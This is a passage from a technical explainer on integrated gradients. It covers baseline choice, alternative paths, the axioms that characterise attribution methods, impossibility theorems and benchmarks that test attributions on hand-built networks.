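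The choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of a single baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues tried using the original image plus Gaussian noise. For x1·x2, if the noise is independent for each input and averages zero, the average output at the baselines is exactly 6, the same as at the input. The attributions therefore sum to zero, and each one is zero. Baselines centred on the input represent missing information poorly because their average is the input itself.

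SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, looks similar but isn't complete. One version multiplies each gradient by the noisy input. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), this version attributes 6 to each variable on average, for a total of 12, which is twice the output.

Averaging also takes more computation. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, the sum converged more slowly for expected gradients than for integrated gradients with one baseline.

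More recent proposals choose the set of baselines to suit the application. *FRInGe* describes work in particle physics that averages over background events, which are collisions without the particle of interest, and other work that gives more weight to baselines judged more suitable. As with Hentschel's weighted baselines, the attributions add up to F(x) minus the weighted average of the model's outputs at the baselines.

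### Experiments that compare baselines

Looking at heatmaps is an unreliable way to choose between baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues showed this by training a network on handwritten digits with a small patch in the top left corner. The patch's brightness encoded the correct digit, and the network learned to use it. An edge detector, which does not use the network, still produced convincing heatmaps that traced the digits. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the patch. The patch was black for the digit 0, so a black baseline would have given the patch no attribution there.

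They also ran a numerical test on 1,000 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They removed the pixels ranked highest under each baseline, replacing them with an average colour or a blurred version, and measured how much of the original logit remained. A faster drop means that the network relied more on the highly ranked pixels. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favours baselines that represent missing information in the same way as the test.

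A second test removed a box around the centre of each heatmap. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that this is because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph anyway.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with the network ResNet18. Their score, DiffID, is the score on an insertion test minus the score on a deletion test. The insertion test adds pixels in order of importance and records the network's confidence along the way. The deletion test removes them in the same order. DiffID is therefore high when confidence rises quickly as the top-ranked pixels are added and falls quickly as they are removed.

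| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The second and third methods use other paths instead of the straight line. For ordinary integrated gradients, replacing the zero baseline with a blurred copy almost doubled the score. But each method did best with a different baseline, so the results don't support a general ranking.

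They do suggest that the usual black image is a weak baseline for the straight path. Morasso and colleagues report that baselines based on average colours also did better than a zero baseline on CLEVR-XAI, an earlier benchmark that tests explanations against a known correct answer.

Morasso and colleagues, who prefer baselines on the decision boundary, also criticise the common practice of keeping only the size of each attribution and discarding its sign. When a model diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, a doctor needs the sign to know whether a larger hippocampus counts for or against the diagnosis.

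Deletion tests can mislead because, as Srinivas and Fleuret found, the holes themselves can disrupt the network's output. Two other tests try to correct for this:

- ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) retrains the network without the top-ranked pixels, as Srinivas and Fleuret did on CIFAR-100. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only one, the new network can switch to the other. A correct attribution then looks like a bad one.
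- ROAD fills the holes in a way that hides their outline, since the shape of the removed area can itself reveal what was in the picture. It needs no retraining.

Kim and colleagues used both tests to compare paths. For ROAD, their score was the confidence left after removing the least important pixels first minus the confidence left after removing the most important first. With ResNet18, their spectral path scored 0.267 and the straight path 0.151. DiffID, ROAR and ROAD depend only on how an explanation ranks the pixels, so multiplying every attribution by ten would change the total without changing any of the three scores.

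Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, which has the rare advantage that its equations are known. They put the slopes of those equations into each attribution formula to compute a reference, then compared it with the network's attributions. For most methods, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built from the matching formula, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with one built from a different formula. Such a reference can show whether a network has learned the physics, but not which baseline is correct, because computing the reference also requires choosing a baseline.

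### Changing the path

Some methods change the path because the straight line passes through unrealistic inputs. Between a black image and a photograph, the line consists of dim copies of the photograph, in which outlines and fine texture brighten at the same rate. Kim and colleagues argue that the fine texture causes erratic gradients, which appear as speckles in the heatmap.

The method treats the difference between the image and the baseline as a table of numbers and uses singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns. The path adds the largest patterns first, so broad shapes tend to appear before details. A setting controls how much the additions of different patterns overlap, and at one extreme the path becomes a straight line.

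Spectral integrated gradients is complete, like any method that integrates the gradient along a path from the baseline x' to the input x, so its attributions sum to f(x) − f(x'). They sum to the model's output f(x) only if the baseline is a root, meaning f(x') = 0.

The new path does affect black pixels, however. Suppose a picture has four pixels in a square, three white and one black, and the baseline is black. If the path adds the patterns strictly one after another, the black pixel's brightness rises to about 0.45 and then returns to 0. The pixel can therefore receive an attribution even though it starts and ends at its baseline value. But the usual definition of path methods doesn't allow a pixel's brightness to rise and then fall along the path.

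The advantage is also limited to images. The spectral path with its standard setting scored lower than the straight path on three of the four combinations of language model and text dataset. The largest patterns in a table of word representations don't seem to correspond to the broad meaning of a text.

*FRInGe* replaces both the baseline and the path. The user specifies a target prediction, by default an equal probability for every class. The method starts at the actual input and changes it in small steps that bring the model's prediction closer to the target. It then integrates the gradient of the chosen class's logit along this path. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the logit at the end of the path, up to numerical error. The path may stop short of the target, and even if it reaches the target, the logit there need not be zero.

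Contrastive integrated gradients, which Vu and colleagues propose for tissue slides, keeps the straight path but attributes the squared distance between the model's logits at the input and at the baseline. Vu and colleagues prove that the method is complete for this squared distance, not for F. If a model's only logit is x1·x2, the attributions at (2, 3) with the baseline (0, 0) are 18 and 18, which add up to 36, the square of the output. Because the distance is squared, the total is the same whether the logit rises or falls by 6.

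## What a correct total says about the individual attributions

Many sets of attributions add up to the same output, and some have nothing to do with the model. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual attributions are right. Researchers have narrowed the choice by proposing further axioms, which are properties that an attribution method should have for every function. With enough axioms, integrated gradients is the only method left. But the axioms don't determine the baseline, and they don't guarantee that the attributions answer a user's question.

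### Conservative heatmaps that explain nothing

Montavon and colleagues give two examples of heatmaps that sum to the model's output, F(x), for every image but don't explain it. One gives each of an image's n pixels the same share, F(x)/n. The other gives the whole output to the first pixel and nothing to the rest. Because the paper's F is never negative, neither heatmap contains a negative value, so both meet all of the paper's formal requirements.

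For x1·x2 at (2, 3), equal shares of the output are 3 and 3, which match the attributions from integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0). The two methods can differ on other functions. For F(x) = x1 at the same point, equal shares give 1 to x2, which has no effect on the output, while integrated gradients gives it 0.

Letzgus and colleagues noted that rescaling can also produce the right total. For example, if the numbers 1 and 2 are picked at random, doubling them gives 2 and 4, which are conservative attributions for an output of 6.

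Montavon and colleagues accept that nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and they rely on the choice of algorithm to supply any they leave out. Sundararajan and colleagues instead tried to list enough properties to determine the method.

### What further axioms rule out

Their 2017 argument uses four axioms besides completeness: implementation invariance (networks that compute the same function get the same attributions), linearity (a weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of their attributions), dummy (an input the model ignores gets zero attribution) and symmetry (interchangeable inputs get equal attributions if their values are equal in both the example and the baseline).

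The table applies these to five methods whose attributions have the right total when the baseline is zero and F(0) = 0. The third method multiplies each input by its slope and rescales the results.

| Method | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Dummy | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Everything to the first input | yes | yes | no | no |
| Input times gradient, rescaled | yes | no | yes | yes |
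| Shapley values | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The rescaled method fails linearity because the scaling factor depends on the function. At (2, 3), it gives attributions of 2 and 0 for x1, and 3 and 3 for x1·x2. Linearity therefore requires 5 and 3 for their sum, x1 + x1·x2, but the method gives about 4.57 and 3.43. Both pairs add up to the output of 8.

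So the axioms do remove the methods that explain nothing. They leave both integrated gradients and Shapley values, which often disagree.

### The 2017 uniqueness claim and its repair

To justify integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and completeness. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, satisfy all the axioms too.

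Lundstrom and colleagues found the first step false as stated. It relies on Friedman's theorem from cost sharing, where shares can't be negative. Attributions for a neural network can be negative, so the theorem doesn't exclude paths that double back. One such path from (1, 1) to (2, 3) gave attributions of −3 and 8 for x1·x2, and the corresponding method satisfies all four axioms. On a path between these points that never doubles back, neither input can get a negative attribution, because x1·x2 increases with both. The method therefore can't be a path method in the intended sense, or an average of such methods.

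The repair by Lundstrom and colleagues adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if F never falls as the inputs move from their baseline values to their actual ones. They prove that, for smooth functions, the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages of one-way path methods.

The proof turns a function that sometimes falls into one that only rises:

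1. Shift and flip the coordinates so that the baseline is zero and every input increases.
2. Add a linear function steep enough to cancel every negative slope. For x1 − x1·x2 on the way from (0, 0) to (2, 3), adding 2·x1 + 2·x2 is enough.
3. Apply Friedman's theorem to the sum, which now behaves like a cost.
4. Subtract the attributions of the linear function, which linearity allows.

Their paper leaves open whether the original axioms alone force a method to be some average of paths, including those that double back.

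The second step of the 2017 argument also had a gap, which Lerma and Lucas found. Symmetry restricts a method only when two inputs have equal values. A method for two inputs could follow the straight line when their values are equal and otherwise raise x1 before x2. For x1·x2, it would attribute 2 to each input at (2, 2), as symmetry requires, but 0 to x1 and 6 to x2 at (2, 3). So symmetry alone does not single out the straight line.

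### Four sets of axioms that leave one method

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (final version 2025) proves four uniqueness results that avoid these problems. One of its axioms is unit invariance, which requires, for example, that the attributions stay the same when we convert an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjust the model to match.

| Distinctive requirement | Meaning | Other axioms used |
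|---|---|---|
| A single one-way path | The method follows one path instead of averaging over several | Symmetry, unit invariance |
| Proportionality | If F depends only on the sum of the inputs, attributions from a zero baseline are proportional to the inputs' values | Completeness, linearity, positivity, unit invariance |
| Symmetric monotonicity | An input whose slope is never larger than another's gets no more credit per unit of change | Completeness, linearity, dummy |
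| Division by powers | In a product of powers, each input's share is proportional to its power | Attributions for Taylor approximations approach those for the function |

The third result needs an extra axiom, or a version of monotonicity that doesn't use derivatives, to cover ReLU networks. The proof of the fourth covers functions that equal their Taylor series.

To see what these requirements exclude, suppose two investors put 1 and 3 into a fund that pays (x1 + x2)³, or 64. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives them 16 and 48, which is 16 per unit invested. Shapley values give them 19 and 45, which is 19 per unit for the smaller investor and 15 for the larger, although the payout depends only on the total invested. These unequal rates violate both proportionality and symmetric monotonicity.

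The example is persuasive for money because all units of money are alike. The paper concedes that proportionality looks more natural in cost sharing than in machine learning, and that there is probably no single best attribution method.

All four results define an attribution method as a rule that takes an input, a baseline and a function. They determine what the rule does with these, but not which baseline to supply. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), integrated gradients can give the attributions (3, 3), (6, 0) or (0, 6), depending on which root is used as the baseline, and all three satisfy the axioms.

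### Two reasonable answers for one function

Even with the baseline fixed, well-motivated axioms can lead to different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0). This could describe a workshop with one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels, enough to build one bicycle.

On the straight path, the point at stage α is (α, 3α), so x1 is always the smaller input. The function's slope is therefore 1 with respect to x1 and 0 with respect to x2, which gives attributions of 1 and 0. For Shapley values, we add the parts one kind at a time. The first kind added produces nothing, and the second completes the bicycle. Averaging over the two orders gives each kind an attribution of 1/2.

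Integrated gradients credits only the frame because the workshop is short of frames, while Shapley values credit both inputs because neither is useful alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

Other answers lie between integrated gradients and Shapley values. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, describe a method that moves the inputs from baseline to input in groups of m, applies integrated gradients to each group in turn, and averages over every order. It gives Shapley values when each group has one input, and integrated gradients when a single group has all of them. They prove that the method satisfies the same eight axioms for every group size, including positivity, unit invariance and the five axioms of the 2017 argument.

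Suppose the workshop's function has a third input that it ignores, such as the colour of the door:

| Group size | Frames | Wheels | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley values) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 (integrated gradients) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When inputs move in groups of two, frames and wheels move together in a third of the orders, and frames then get all the credit. In the other orders, whichever moves last gets all the credit. Every row has the right total and satisfies all eight axioms.

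The practical argument for integrated gradients is easier to settle, because exact Shapley values require averaging over every possible order of the inputs, and a 28 by 28 pixel image has about 3.2 × 10¹⁹³⁰ orders. Sampling the orders reduces the work, but Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that the model is evaluated on mixtures of input and baseline that may look unlike anything in the training data.

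### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the input would raise the output, and an attribution of zero as a sign that the input doesn't matter. Both readings can be wrong, even for a function of one variable. The baseline in each row below is 0, which is a root, and the input is 2:

| Function | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
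|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3x up to x = 1, then 4 − x | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| x up to x = 1, then 2 − x | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two functions get the same attribution, but a small increase in x raises one output and lowers the other. The third gets an attribution of zero, although its output changes with x. Any complete method would give these same attributions, because with one input the attribution has to equal F(x) − F(x').

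Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, extend this to many inputs. A user looks at the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours, A or B, the model shows when one input varies within a small range around its current value. A might be "the output rises" and B "the output falls". The theorem needs three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linearity here only has to hold for models that are sums of one-input functions, where each input must get the attribution of its own function.
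- The baseline value of the input lies outside the small range. If there are many baselines, some of them must.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow A or B inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.

Let p be the user's chance of correctly answering A, for the least favourable model that behaves like A, and let q be the same for B. Then, however the user interprets the attributions,

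p + q ≤ 1

A user who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets p = q = 1/2, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The proof builds a model that depends only on the input in question. By linearity and completeness, that input's attribution must equal the model's output minus its output at the baseline. Reshaping the function far from the input changes the output at the baseline but not the local behaviour, so any local behaviour can occur with any attribution.

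The result does not apply to linear models, because their slopes are the same everywhere. It also does not apply to the plain gradient over a small enough range, because the gradient measures local behaviour directly. The result concerns what a user can infer from a list of attributions, whereas Srinivas and Fleuret's impossibility result concerned what the list can store.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the inference fails for ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues address that with a simple family of functions, a·xⁿ − x, where a is random and the input is 1. For a certain range of baselines, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

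They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured how the output changed. They then tested whether the attributions could be used to predict if raising the input would help more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the input. Integrated gradients and Shapley-based attributions were close to guessing in almost all experiments. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros was generally worse than one with every input at its minimum. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

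These questions concern small changes around the input, which suits the local methods. Integrated gradients is meant to explain the change from the baseline, and the results don't show that it divides that change badly. But the results do count against a common use of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, a conclusion the values alone can't support.

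They recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and recording the output. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a model's sensitivity to it more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the output can't change too steeply. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works only for narrow questions.

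Schut and colleagues reply that completeness and linearity limit performance on some tasks but not on all. Their method has both properties, and it beat nine configurations of other methods in a deletion test on three image classifiers. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the theorem concerns small changes to one input, while deleting many pixels is a large change, often towards something like the baseline.

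### Tests on networks with known rules

When an attribution for a trained network looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the attribution is bad or the network behaves strangely. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoid this problem by setting the weights by hand. They built 14 networks that each detect one chemical pattern in a molecule, and found no errors in tests on millions of real molecules. They therefore know which atoms each prediction depends on.

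The baseline sets every feature of every atom to zero. The networks then detect no pattern and output 0, so the baseline is a root and the attributions are conservative.

For each molecule, the test measures how often an atom in the pattern ranks above an atom outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The researchers tried two final layers. One takes the maximum over the atoms, and the other combines them smoothly and then caps the result, so it returns exactly 0 or 1 for a real molecule.

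| Method | Maximum | Capped output |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Input times gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |

The capped output is flat at the input, so input times gradient does no better than guessing, while integrated gradients still includes the slopes along the path. With the maximum, only one copy of a repeated pattern gets any gradient, so the score in the first column is lower.

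With the capped output, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns. For one of the others, about 15% of molecules had some error. For another, a carbon atom outside the pattern outranked atoms inside it in two molecules. Changing that carbon on its own never affects the prediction. But partway along the path, when all the atoms are only partly present and the network is near its threshold, the carbon briefly raises a neighbouring atom's activation. Integrated gradients adds up these temporary slopes, so it attributes part of the output to the carbon.

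Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made the problem worse by rebuilding one network with extra layers that pass redundant signals between neighbouring atoms. The rebuilt network makes the same predictions for real molecules, but integrated gradients now spreads credit to atoms outside the pattern. The average score is still 0.97, yet only 7.6% of molecules get a perfect ranking. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two networks can differ on the partial molecules along the path, which are not real molecules. The attributions have the same total for both networks, since each output goes from 0 to 1.

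The researchers warn against using the benchmark to rank attribution methods, because hand-built networks can't show how common these failures are in trained ones. The scores depend only on the order of the atoms, which the test ranks by the sum of the absolute values of each atom's attributions. These sums no longer have to add up to the model's output.

### The case for a complete account

Completeness is still useful for finding omissions, such as the credit that input times gradient fails to give for the saturated function. Sundararajan and colleagues present it as a "sanity check" that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive.

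Schut and colleagues point out that a correct total also gives each attribution a scale. The attributions are in the same units as the output, so people can compare them as amounts, which a ranking of inputs doesn't allow.

In a post, Apollo Research argues for using integrated gradients inside networks. Researchers who look for circuits want to know how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next, and they need numbers they can compare across thousands of pairs. A reader objected that nobody needs completeness, and one of the post's authors replied that numbers without some such bound hardly count as attributions.

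The post adds an axiom suited to hidden layers. A layer's activations form a vector, and the choice of coordinates is largely arbitrary. If we rotate the coordinates until the vector lies along one axis, that axis should get all the credit, since the others are at zero. Take the activations (3, 4) with a baseline of zero. In rotated coordinates they become (5, 0), and the straight path stays on the first axis. A path that raises the first activation to 3 and then the second to 4 leaves that axis and returns to it, so the other axis can pick up credit. The post concludes that only integrated gradients satisfies this axiom together with the earlier ones. But its proof sketch starts from the same reading of Friedman's theorem as the 2017 paper, so it also needs the positivity axiom.

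Integrated gradients also takes less computation than switching off features when there are many pairs to test. To test every pair between two layers of 1,000 features, switching off features takes a million runs of the network, while integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50,000 forward and backward passes. For a single pair, switching off the feature takes less computation.

Totals are harder to preserve from one layer to the next. Suppose the baseline for every layer is its average activation, and a ReLU receives −1 half the time and 3 the other half. Its average input is 1 and its average output is 1.5, but an input of 1 produces an output of 1. When the ReLU receives 3, the attribution to its input is 3 − 1 = 2, while its output is 1.5 above its baseline. A baseline of zero avoids this mismatch for a ReLU without a bias, but not for a sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its input is zero.

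Apollo Research also gives up completeness when it combines attributions across many inputs. If one feature contributes 2 to another in one text and −2 in the next, the average is 0, which hides a strong connection. Apollo therefore squares the attributions, averages them and takes the square root, which gives 2. This measures the strength of the connection, but the combined attributions no longer sum to a meaningful total.
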